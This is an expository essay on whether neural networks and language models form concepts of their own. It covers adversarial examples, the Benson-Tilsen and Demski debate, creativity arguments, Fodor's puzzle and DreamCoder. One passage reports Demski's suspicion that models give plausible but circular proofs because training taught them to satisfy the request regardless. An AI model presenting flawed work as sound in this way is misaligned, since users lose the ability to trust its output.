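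The puzzle doesn't show that networks learn concepts like grue. A camera registers green directly, while a system that tracked grue would also need the date, so green would be easier for most learners to learn. But this explanation relies on how cameras work as well as on the emeralds, so anyone who gives it accepts that the data alone do not determine which concept is learned.

### Training on patterns people cannot see

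The best-known evidence that networks use patterns foreign to people comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. In one case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for people to notice, and a network that had recognised the panda labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An image designed to fool one network often fooled others trained on different data, and often produced the same wrong label. Many researchers assumed that such networks had learned accidental noise in their training data, but networks trained on different data would be unlikely to learn the same noise.

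Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered pixels carry real information about the classes. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

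E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose a feature for an animal's shape scores 0.8 on average, and an attacker can lower the score by only 0.1. The feature is robust because its score is still 0.7 after the attack. A feature for fine texture might score 0.5, but if an attacker can lower that by 0.9, the score falls to −0.4 and the feature points to the wrong class. The texture feature is therefore useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

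To test whether non-robust features are enough on their own, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a random target class, altered the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the photograph to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "ship", so to a person the new training set was full of mistakes. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

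In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that every picture of a dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible content of these pictures would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%. The researchers repeated both versions on a restricted form of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet photographs |
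|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Ordinary training does not favor ears or a tail over a pattern that people can't see but that predicts the class equally well. Other research suggested the same. Communications of the ACM reported that when Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University filtered the high-frequency detail out of images, the networks they tested performed worse.

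Eric Wallace, one of several researchers who published responses, objected that the new labels came from a network that had learned from correct labels. Information about the classes could therefore have leaked from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the leaked information. They defended the claim that these features are predictive, but did not settle whether they are properties of dogs and ships or products of the way networks process images.

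### Real patterns or artefacts

Researchers had mostly argued about whether the patterns were noise or a real part of the data. Buckner suggested that some might be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for example, helps show where the light source is, but it is not an object in the scene. Buckner also described cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him visual migraines. He had them nowhere else during his stay, so a migraine was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a property of the forest.

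However, a pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people, and these contrasts may explain why a mating display works. Buckner proposed checking whether different learning methods find the same pattern in the same data. In the longer version of his paper, he added a test by intervention, using the example that migraine medicine would change a migraine aura but not the trees a person is looking at.

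Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, carried out something close to the first check. They made one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust features, and used each to train four kinds of system. One kind learned from labels, and the other three learned without them, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. The researchers then used linear probes to test how well each system's representations separated the classes. On CIFAR-10, systems trained on robust features retained at least 79% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary images under every method, while systems trained on non-robust features retained only 31% under the worst method.

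Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the case for calling them concepts, because concepts have to be reusable and these features were of little use outside the task that produced them. But both sets of features came from networks trained on labels. Systems trained in other ways may use invisible patterns of their own, and adversarial examples made for one kind of training rarely fooled systems trained in another.

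In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that the new networks could classify ordinary images. They also argued that there are two types of adversarial examples. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks with the same design as the one under attack, each from a different random start. If an altered image also changed the combined prediction of these four, they took it to exploit a pattern in the data. If it fooled only the original network, they called it an "adversarial bug", meaning a flaw in that network's particular weights. Very weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data.

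The researchers also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while examples designed to fool only one network went back to the true label about 86% of the time. So some adversarial examples are quirks of one network, but many exploit patterns that other networks also learn. Those patterns could still be artefacts, because four networks of the same design may share a distortion.

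Some adversarial patterns may also be less foreign than they seem. Buckner describes a study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which labels a computer would give them. People guessed correctly far more often than chance. Many of these were nonsense images with visible patterns, though, so the study is weaker evidence about images altered in ways too small to see.

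### The right picture from a disordered network

Adversarial examples reveal foreign patterns through a network's mistakes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues instead compared networks that produce the same correct output. They hypothesised that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when disconnected parts of the network each do a job that one shared part could do, like a program with the same routine pasted into several files. It is entangled when things that should vary separately affect each other. In an image generator, changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees in the background.

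The researchers chose networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes the position of one pixel, given by two coordinates and the distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces one picture. Researchers can draw each hidden unit's activations the same way to see how the network builds the picture step by step.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an algorithm varied the networks behind them to make the next generation. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, to train it to reproduce the skull. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

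The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that shows no symmetry until the final output. When the researchers varied individual weights in the bred network, one opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense as changes to a skull.

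The researchers also tested whether the trained network was just as orderly as the bred one, but along combinations of units. They used a standard technique to look for a better set of directions in the activations, and they varied many weights at once along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one produced meaningful variations.

The comparison is seriously limited because it covers only the skull and two other Picbreeder images, and each network learned only one picture. Training never rewarded the skull network for treating symmetry as a general rule, whereas a network trained on millions of faces might benefit from representing symmetry once and reusing it. People also chose the bred network's ancestors because they found the pictures interesting, which may have favoured networks that varied in ways people find meaningful. The experiment therefore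 cannot separate the effects of gradient descent from those of human selection. Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy one and do not claim that gradient descent always produces this disorder.

Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine every time. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of object, but wrong answers alone cannot establish that. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become harder to find in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain. If so, researchers would need to intervene on the networks to find it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as two representations that match on all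 observed data but differ under intervention.

If large networks are fractured in this way, they may lack some human concepts without having foreign ones in their place. The trained skull network, for example, seems to have no concept of symmetry, not even a foreign one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that human-like output does not guarantee human-like concepts, but it does little to show that networks form their own concepts.

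### Human and non-human concepts together

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben expects networks to have a mixture of human and non-human concepts. His example is a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use their overall shape, or details that people also notice, such as shoelaces. It could also use a typical sweater texture that people ignore, or an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background. He thinks networks may use all of these.

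Part of his evidence for human concepts comes from probing and steering. For example, researchers used these methods to find that an image network relied on the colour red to classify fire engines. But researchers must first supply examples of a concept, so they can find only concepts that people already have. Even a long list of these concepts is very weak evidence of how many non-human ones the network contains. Engineers can also reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, often with little extra data. This shows that some of the network's features are general, but people need not share them.

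Freiesleben's case for non-human concepts relies mainly on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, so the later doubts about whether non-robust features are reusable also weaken it. He speculates that the useful predictive concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. This is plausible, but nobody has a way to count such concepts.

He also draws a different lesson from the panda. Even if its altered fur resembles a gibbon's to the network, the animal's shape should outweigh the texture. A network might therefore have much the same features as a person but weigh them in a way that is foreign to people.

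Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. A network's non-human concept could likewise become a human one if someone learned to use and explain it. Researchers have tried to bring this about with chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

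## The view that today's systems reuse human concepts and originate none

An image network trained on photographs can group things partly in its own way, but a language model could pick up thousands of concepts from human writing without forming any itself. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks today's models do roughly this. He sketched the argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) and defended it against Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Their dialogue is about how soon AI might surpass people at almost everything, but much of it concerns whether language models can form concepts.

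### Originating and copying

Benson-Tilsen says someone has an idea "originarily" if it arises in their own thinking, and non-originarily if, for example, they copy it. In his example, a child learns to think about chairs largely on her own, rather than by copying the concept from adults, and then learns that "chair" is the word for them. He accepts that words also help people think and pass ideas on, but he believes children do most of their learning originarily and that language models and image generators do not.

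Whoever first has an idea that is new to humanity must have originated it, but it is also possible to originate an idea that others already have. The image network with its snout detector does this, as do the child with the chair and a mathematician who proves a theorem without knowing that someone published it a century earlier. When a commenter pointed out that few people ever advance a scientific field, Benson-Tilsen replied that nearly all children have the relevant ability. They rarely discover anything new because earlier generations found the easy things first.

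A language model could then, in principle, refute him by forming on its own a concept that people have had for centuries. This is hard to show, because almost any old concept appears somewhere in the model's training text and the model could have copied it. Much of the debate has therefore been about concepts and insights that are new to people, which is a stricter standard than his claim requires.

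In his 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen called a language model's concepts "fixed, partial concepts", which the model can combine and use for deductions within some range. Human concepts can also grow and change to fit a new context. A biologist hearing of a "computer virus" for the first time could work out which parts of her idea of a virus still applied, and might come away with a broader idea of infection. Benson-Tilsen expects a trained model to reach a point where it cannot follow a new analogy, well before a person would. He also expects its concepts to be mostly "in the data", a phrase he admits is vague.

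One possible explanation is that a model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it cannot permanently learn anything afterwards. Several commenters on the dialogue thought that continual learning and a long-term memory would supply most of what is missing. But Benson-Tilsen thinks a model that kept training in the same way would still need too many examples and not rework its concepts as people do.

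### Evidence that models lack the ability

Benson-Tilsen first points to AI systems' weak performance on novel tasks. Demski gave an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. When he used a language model as an interactive textbook, he found no flaw in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way. A person who talks fluently about category theory usually has an intuitive understanding of its objects and can say what would change if one of them lost a property. Benson-Tilsen calls it a "broken inference" to assume the same of a language model, because developers train models on tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data.

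Models also need far more data than people do. A child picks up a word from a few examples, while a language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Benson-Tilsen thinks this suggests that the model gets its concepts from the number of examples and lacks whatever allows a child to learn from so few.

His remaining sign is that models do little with what they know. A person who had mastered medicine, chemistry, law and every other subject in a model's training text would presumably notice connections that specialists had missed. In 2025 Demski agreed that such a person could do many things that the models could not.

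People who form new concepts mostly publish their results and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas. Benson-Tilsen regards mathematicians who wrote about how they think, such as Pólya and Hadamard, as rare exceptions, and he doubts that anyone could write down most of what goes on in their mind during a discovery. Training a model on even a large amount of published work therefore gives it very little practice at forming concepts.

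These signs show that the ability was poor in the models of the time, which is weaker than showing that models originate nothing. Poor performance could also have other causes. Benson-Tilsen himself attributes "a tiny but nonzero amount" of flexible intelligence to a trained model. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people conclude that the model has more of it than they thought. His more distinctive claim is that they should also conclude that the task requires less of it than they thought.

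### Demski's replies

Demski accepted all three weaknesses but doubted they were built into the technology. On data, he pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the text, the models became about as competent as GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen asked why he should be impressed by something so much worse than current models. Demski answered that the budgets were small and that he would once have predicted even this was impossible. He added that larger models generally learn more from each example, so the weaknesses might shrink as models grow.

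Demski gave more weight to changes in training methods. The early GPT models learned only to predict human text, which limited them at best to what people can write in large quantities. With ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns which answers people prefer and its scores guide further training. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so the limit rose to human judgement. The first "reasoning models" appeared in September 2024. They train on problems that a computer can grade, which reinforces the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. For such problems, neither human writing nor human judgement sets the limit. Demski hoped that some of the improvement would carry over to other problems and expected more changes of this size.

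Demski also asked how far a system could get without Benson-Tilsen's kind of creativity. A participant in an earlier live debate between the two men had suggested that language models offer a way to reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from what people already know. Suppose one paper reports that a compound always blocks a certain enzyme, and another, in a different field, reports that a bacterium cannot survive without that enzyme. Together they imply that the compound will kill the bacterium if it reaches the enzyme, even if nobody has read both papers. Demski thought that a system with all such conclusions would answer questions that depend on expertise better than any human expert, and would already be quite dangerous. He also imagined an "inductive closure" that adds the patterns one can infer from existing knowledge, and cited an experiment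 in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated. Benson-Tilsen thought the models in that experiment had only attached a new label to things they could already represent.

The deductive closure shows how much a system might discover with borrowed concepts, so it does not answer the charge that the concepts are borrowed. It arguably includes new concepts too, because people can define new terms using old ones, but it would contain countless useless definitions for every useful one. Telling the useful ones from the useless ones is a large part of what Benson-Tilsen thinks models cannot do. Demski's more direct reply was about theorem-proving. He supposed that Benson-Tilsen expected models to improve by memorising how to prove more and more theorems. Demski expected that at some point a model could improve only by inventing abstractions suited to the problem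 at hand, and that training would then reward it for that.

Demski also argued that a system need not be fully creative to speed up the research that would make it so. If models did the programming and ran the experiments, human researchers would have more time for ideas, and the next major change in training would come sooner. He said that in some parts of AI, a professor's vision can take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If models cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea and learn quickly from the results.

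Benson-Tilsen agreed that models could speed up research, but doubted they would more than double the pace of the research that matters. He argued that most scientists never have a deep enough idea, and that more free time would not change that. He also thought the leading companies were working on other things. Another participant in the live debate compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, because he offered a fix for each shortcoming without a general account of their causes. Demski replied that capability researchers can work this way because they can try again whenever a fix fails.

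### What Demski conceded

Early in the exchange, Demski put the chance of AI far more capable than people by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. By the end he was "down to something like 30%". Major changes in training had come roughly once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI assistants began to speed up research substantially. Those changes, or larger models alone, would have to produce assistants capable of major innovation. He also stopped simply extrapolating the progress from GPT-1, which he thought wrote like an elementary-school pupil, to the graduate-level models of 2024. People had written nearly all the training data, so that progress could stop within the human range.

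He still thought models had slightly more than no creativity, and worried that sceptics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI could not yet do. But he recognised that his argument about faster research might depend on whether models had any creativity, since an AI-driven wave of innovation may never start if the AI contributes no ideas. Benson-Tilsen said at the end that he had still not heard much evidence that models were even slightly creative.

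Some of the evidence they shared is now out of date. Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it typically gave a plausible argument that assumed the conclusion somewhere. He found that newer models still made errors, but the errors were harder to spot. He suspected that training had taught the models to satisfy the request no matter what. He had not yet repeated his category-theory conversations with a reasoning model. Since then, an OpenAI model has disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, one of several mathematical results from 2026. Sceptics can no longer use failures like the ones Demski saw to argue that language models cannot prove anything new, though they can still argue that a new proof does not require a new concept.

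### Had a language model produced a novel insight?

Earlier in 2025, Demski had asked readers of the same forum whether a language model had ever produced an insight that helped a scientific or mathematical project and did not seem to be in the training data. Cole Wyeth, another contributor, had claimed that language models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but could not do novel research. Demski had heard a rumour that a model had come up with a useful idea in chemistry, and he asked whether anyone could confirm it or give another example. Wyeth predicted that nobody could, while Demski thought it plausible that somebody would.

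One of the best answers described a report by Derya Unutmaz, a widely cited immunologist, that OpenAI's o1-pro had suggested new ideas for immunotherapy. One was that T cells, which attack infected and cancerous cells, might become exhausted because current therapies stimulate them too often. The person who posted the example said they could not judge how novel it was. Another answer described a model's contribution to a mathematical result, but Wyeth thought the model had only filled in a step that the researchers could have done themselves. Months later he still considered the examples weak. According to Demski, however, Wyeth accepted one reply as a convincing but unexciting case of innovation.

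Other readers thought it was the wrong question, because a program that printed random words would eventually print an insight. They wanted to know whether a model could generate and recognise insights about as often as a human scientist. This standard is more informative, because a single real insight is enough to refute the claim that models can never have one but is little evidence of a dependable ability.

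The disagreement extended beyond one forum. In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were getting useful new ideas from the company's latest models. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) discussed his claim and warned that experts might struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. By August 2026 Wyeth's prediction was much harder to defend. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a short note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, stated that language models had made novel discoveries in many fields. Using public data, it loosely concluded that discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, while discovery of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically.

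None of this settles whether AI systems can originate concepts. The T cell suggestion, for example, could be new and correct, but it relates the timing of a stimulus to the exhaustion of a cell, and immunologists already had both concepts. A software vulnerability is usually a new instance of a known kind of flaw.

### Productivity and creativity

Some philosophers would deny that even a long list of discoveries shows creativity. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (2026), a paper under peer review, separates creativity from productivity, which is the ability to combine given elements into new structures according to a system or set of rules. Grammar makes people productive by letting them build endless sentences from a limited vocabulary. In the paper's sense, people are creative because they use this ability in ways that suit their situation but aren't forced by it.

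The distinction goes back to Descartes, who thought a machine could utter words when something acted on it but could not arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. The linguist Noam Chomsky later argued that the theory of computation explains how a finite brain can produce unlimited sentences, but not how people choose what to say. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli, Chomsky objected that one can identify the supposed stimulus only after hearing the response. This objection doesn't apply to a language model, because its stimulus is the prompt, which is known before the model responds.

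According to the paper, this is also true of agents (language models that plan and act over many steps), because their actions can still be traced to a person's goal or some other input. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, discussed forming unions and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had registered the agents and told them what to post about, and the software regularly prompted them to take part. Starting an agent at random would not help either, because random behaviour is free of stimuli but not appropriate. The paper likewise treats the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as an impressive product of a system responding to its input.

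This argument gives little support to the view that AI systems originate no concepts. A mathematician who invents a concept to answer a colleague's question has also responded to a prompt, and the concept is still hers. Someone can also chat freely all day without forming a new concept. The argument also relies on the claim that nobody has found causes that fully explain human speech, and the paper allows that someone still might.

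*On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's division of creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, and exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or system of rules. Transformational creativity changes the system itself, as mathematicians did when they dropped one of Euclid's assumptions and developed new geometries. Franceschelli and Musolesi think AI agents already have the first two. They mention that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions.

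Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that agents have reached transformational creativity, because a language model chooses each word according to a statistical model of human language and so remains within the conceptual space that people have already laid out. The same limit would apply to any new tools that agents write for themselves, since the same model writes them. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because it comes close to the argument, which Millière and Buckner reject, that a system trained to predict words can do nothing else. Franceschelli and Musolesi also allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. Training on automatically graded problems might do that, but whether it has is an empirical question. They think it may be impossible to design a systematic test for transformational creativity, and expect people to recognise it only when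 agents produce something like a new geometry or a new approach to programming.

### What would count against the view

When commenters asked Benson-Tilsen what language models would fail to do in the next few years, he said they would not come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found as interesting and relevant as human ones, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. In the 2025 dialogue he said that a factor of 1,000 or 3,000 might have expressed the last point better. He meant that no model could match the leading ones after training on only ten times as much text as the books a well-read person has read by the age of 40.

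He gave these predictions reluctantly, because he thought someone could satisfy the wording without doing what he had in mind. For example, a developer could train a small model on the activations of a large one and claim to have used very little data, although the large model had already done the learning.

The mathematical indicator has a similar loophole. A commenter suggested that Benson-Tilsen should be surprised if a language model solved a problem by introducing a definition that people found compelling and useful. Benson-Tilsen answered that a short program could print thousands of definitions from a single template, such as a topological space (a set with a notion of nearness) in which every subset with one property also has another, by filling in the two properties from a list. Some of the definitions would probably be new and useful, but the program would not understand any of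 them. He would be impressed if a model had been the first to arrive at one of the standard notions of curvature. He would be more alarmed by a model that produced good concepts about as often as a human scientist in a field that needed them.

This objection holds for the definition-printing program, which cannot tell a good definition from a bad one. It is weaker against a system that selects one definition, uses it to prove something difficult and applies it again elsewhere. Such a system would be doing most of what mathematicians do with a new concept, however it had generated the candidates. Another commenter similarly argued that human creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that clever people have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently.

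A cleaner test would rule out copying. Benson-Tilsen suggested deleting every mention of angular momentum (a measure of how much rotation an object carries) from a model's training text, then checking whether the model could learn to reason about it from a few examples. He later called the example confused. Physicists developed the concept gradually, alongside many others, so it is unclear what else one would have to delete. He also said he would not be very surprised if a near-future model passed.

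A test suggested in the comments on his 2023 post avoids this problem. A system would start from only the axioms of set theory, with no human proofs, problems or libraries, and would have to solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see" and agreed that it would probably mean the system had invented interesting concepts. He was much less sure about a score of just over 25%, because some problems may need more calculation than new ideas. AI systems have since won gold medals at the Olympiad, but they had learned from human mathematics, so their results do not meet this test.

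Benson-Tilsen also objects to the demand for such tests. People judge every day whether someone understands a subject without first agreeing on a measurable criterion, and he thinks he should be able to judge a language model the same way. That is reasonable in conversation, but it makes his view hard to refute, since he can always reply that a particular success took less understanding than it seemed to. Finding a non-human concept inside a model might not change his mind either. He expects that language models already compress text in ways people do not, and that researchers might extract some new concepts from them. But he predicts that these concepts would have taken far more data to form than human concepts and would be less widely useful.

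In a later comment, he wrote that he now finds it plausible that models will show a limited ability to originate concepts, and that a few of those concepts will be new to people. He would still be surprised if models produced many concepts that people found as interesting and useful as their own.

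## The view that learning and search can produce new concepts

Benson-Tilsen thinks children form most of their concepts on their own and language models do not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new concept. If he was right, training could not teach a machine one either. People who think machines can form new concepts therefore need to answer Fodor's argument, and some researchers have built programs that seem to provide an answer.

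### Fodor's puzzle

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people do not learn most of their concepts, and he restated the argument at a symposium transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005). His premise was that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. Someone who learns a card game by watching may guess that any red face card is a wild card, then check the guess against the next few hands. To make that guess, the person must already have the concepts "red" and "face card". On this account, people can build complex concepts out of simpler ones, but they cannot learn the simplest ones, the primitives, because they would need those concepts to state the hypothesis. Fodor added that most everyday concepts are primitive, and so are not learned.

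Most critics attacked the claim that everyday concepts are primitive, but it is hard to refute. Even the Harvard psychologist Susan Carey, who rejects Fodor's conclusion, agrees in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011) that nobody can express "cause", "seven", "gold" or "dog" in terms of what the senses detect.

By 2005 Fodor thought he could do without that claim. If "bachelor" just means "unmarried man", a person learning the concept has to confirm that it applies to unmarried men, and so has to think about being an unmarried man. But anyone who can think about that already has the concept "bachelor". Fodor allowed that experience might trigger a concept without any learning, much as a gosling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees, so he did not conclude that every concept is present at birth.

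Fodor also rejected the view, common in psychology, that having a concept consists in being able to sort things. He held that people sort dogs from other animals by thinking about which ones are dogs, and that nobody can sort what they cannot think about. An image network that sorts dogs is an awkward case for him, because either it can think about dogs or sorting does not require thought.

A defender of Fodor can apply the puzzle to networks too, even though training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, without any stated hypothesis. The defender can treat every possible setting of the weights as a hypothesis, and the engineers fixed the range of settings when they chose the network's layout. *fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, sums up this part of his argument as "no induction without a hypothesis space". On this reading, training only selects from concepts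 that the network could already represent.

### Carey's answer

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) argues that people can learn new primitives, because not all learning consists of testing hypotheses. For example, an animal that feels sick some time after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food. It learns this from one experience, without comparing possible explanations.

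Her best-known example is how children learn numbers. Babies can represent roughly how many things are in a group, but not the difference between exactly seven and exactly eight. Toddlers then learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they would a nursery rhyme. The words are placeholders, with an order but no numerical meaning. Children learn what "one" means, later "two" and then "three", by matching the words to small groups of objects. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and they extend this to the rest of the list, so "seven" comes to mean one more than six. The number words acquire their meanings together, from their places in the list, so children do not define "seven" using concepts they already had. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping.

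The philosopher Georges Rey defended Fodor's position against her, partly by objecting that she had not dealt with Goodman's puzzle about "grue". The counting a child has seen fits the rule that each word means one more than the last, but it also fits a rule in which the meanings start again after "ten". Rey also distinguished possessing a concept (having the potential to use it) from manifesting it (being able to use it now). He allowed that bootstrapping might make a possessed concept manifest, but denied that it could create a new one.

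Carey called this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". Every physicist who thinks about quarks had the potential to do so as a baby, but that does not explain how anyone came to think about them. She answered Goodman's puzzle by saying that she was explaining how children learn, which does not require her to justify their inductions. Her first reply is convincing, but the second leaves open why children settle on the ordinary rule. This may partly be because they start with a preference for it.

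Jean Mandler, a psychologist at the 2005 symposium, proposed that babies start with about 16 spatial notions, such as "path", "container" and "contact". In her view, a baby's first concept of an animal is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Mandler thought babies form such concepts by redescribing what they see in simpler terms, without testing hypotheses. Some computer programs also start with a small set of basic elements and build on them.

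### Building a library

When the learner is a program, researchers can list everything it had at the start. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing short programs and expands its own programming language as it goes. In a typical task, it sees several lists of numbers, each paired with a sorted copy, and has to find a program that turns the first list of each pair into the second.

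DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and adds the useful ones to a library as new commands. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network on problems it has solved and random problems generated from the library. The network then suggests which commands to try in the next search.

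The system selects which fragments to keep by how much they shorten its programs. Suppose a fragment of six symbols appears in five programs. Writing it out each time takes 5 × 6 = 30 symbols. Defining it once takes six symbols, and if each call takes one more, the total is 6 + 5 = 11. If the fragment appeared only once, defining and calling it would take seven symbols instead of six. In general, a fragment of s symbols that appears n times is worth defining when ns > s + n.

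DreamCoder uses a probabilistic version of this calculation, in which a less probable library or program counts as longer. It looks for the library L that minimises

−log P(L) + Σₓ min over ρ of [−log P(x | ρ) − log P(ρ | L)]

The first term is the description length of the library. The sum adds, for every task x, the description length of the shortest program ρ that DreamCoder can get by rewriting its solution with the library's commands. For tasks with fixed answers, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't, which rules out programs that fail.

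The fragments that programs share are often hard to see. In one example, DreamCoder wrote a program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. It searched about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways of writing the programs, stored in a compact form, and found that both could use a fragment that applies some operation to every item in a list, which programmers call "map". Map is more useful than an abbreviation for either program because it leaves the operation blank, so it can be used in new tasks.

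A larger vocabulary also makes harder problems solvable. While practising on 109 list problems, DreamCoder learned a command that keeps only the items that pass a test. It used this to find the largest number in a list, then the nth largest, and then to sort the whole list. The sorting program took five calls in the expanded language and 32 in the original one. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find the 32-call version. DreamCoder possessed "the nth largest" from the start in Rey's sense, but it could not have found the sorting program in any realistic time without first making that concept manifest. This supports Carey's view that manifest concepts are the ones that matter.

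The learned commands were also useful on new problems. Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In drawing and tower-building, it solved nearly all the problems that the researchers had held back from training. None of the alternatives, including a version that could not add to its library, solved more than 60%.

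Ellis and colleagues also gave DreamCoder numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It started with arithmetic and some commands for handling lists, and after eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. In the process, it built commands for adding and multiplying vectors, and a general template for inverse-square laws, in which doubling the distance cuts a force to a quarter. It used the template for both gravity and electric force.

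These concepts were new to DreamCoder, but physicists already had them. The researchers also helped by taking the laws from exam "cheat sheets" and supplying data that obeyed them. People had already worked out which quantities to measure and which belonged together. A learner that shortens its programs will discover vectors if enough of its tasks involve them. DreamCoder did not choose its own problems, though Ellis and colleagues call doing so an important next step.

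In another domain, DreamCoder learned patterns from columns of text collected from the web. It inferred a pattern from strings such as "-00:16:05.9" and generated new examples. Ellis and colleagues describe the pattern as a concept that people may find unfamiliar, but whoever designed the data format presumably already had it.

### The warning from AM

In another experiment, DreamCoder started with a few basic commands from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and rediscovered much of the standard toolkit for processing lists. This took about five days on 64 processors. Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, and an earlier program that used it showed how much a starting language can contribute to a discovery.

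*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes AM, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s to explore elementary mathematics. AM started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for forming and judging new concepts. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. Unlike DreamCoder, it had no list of problems to solve.

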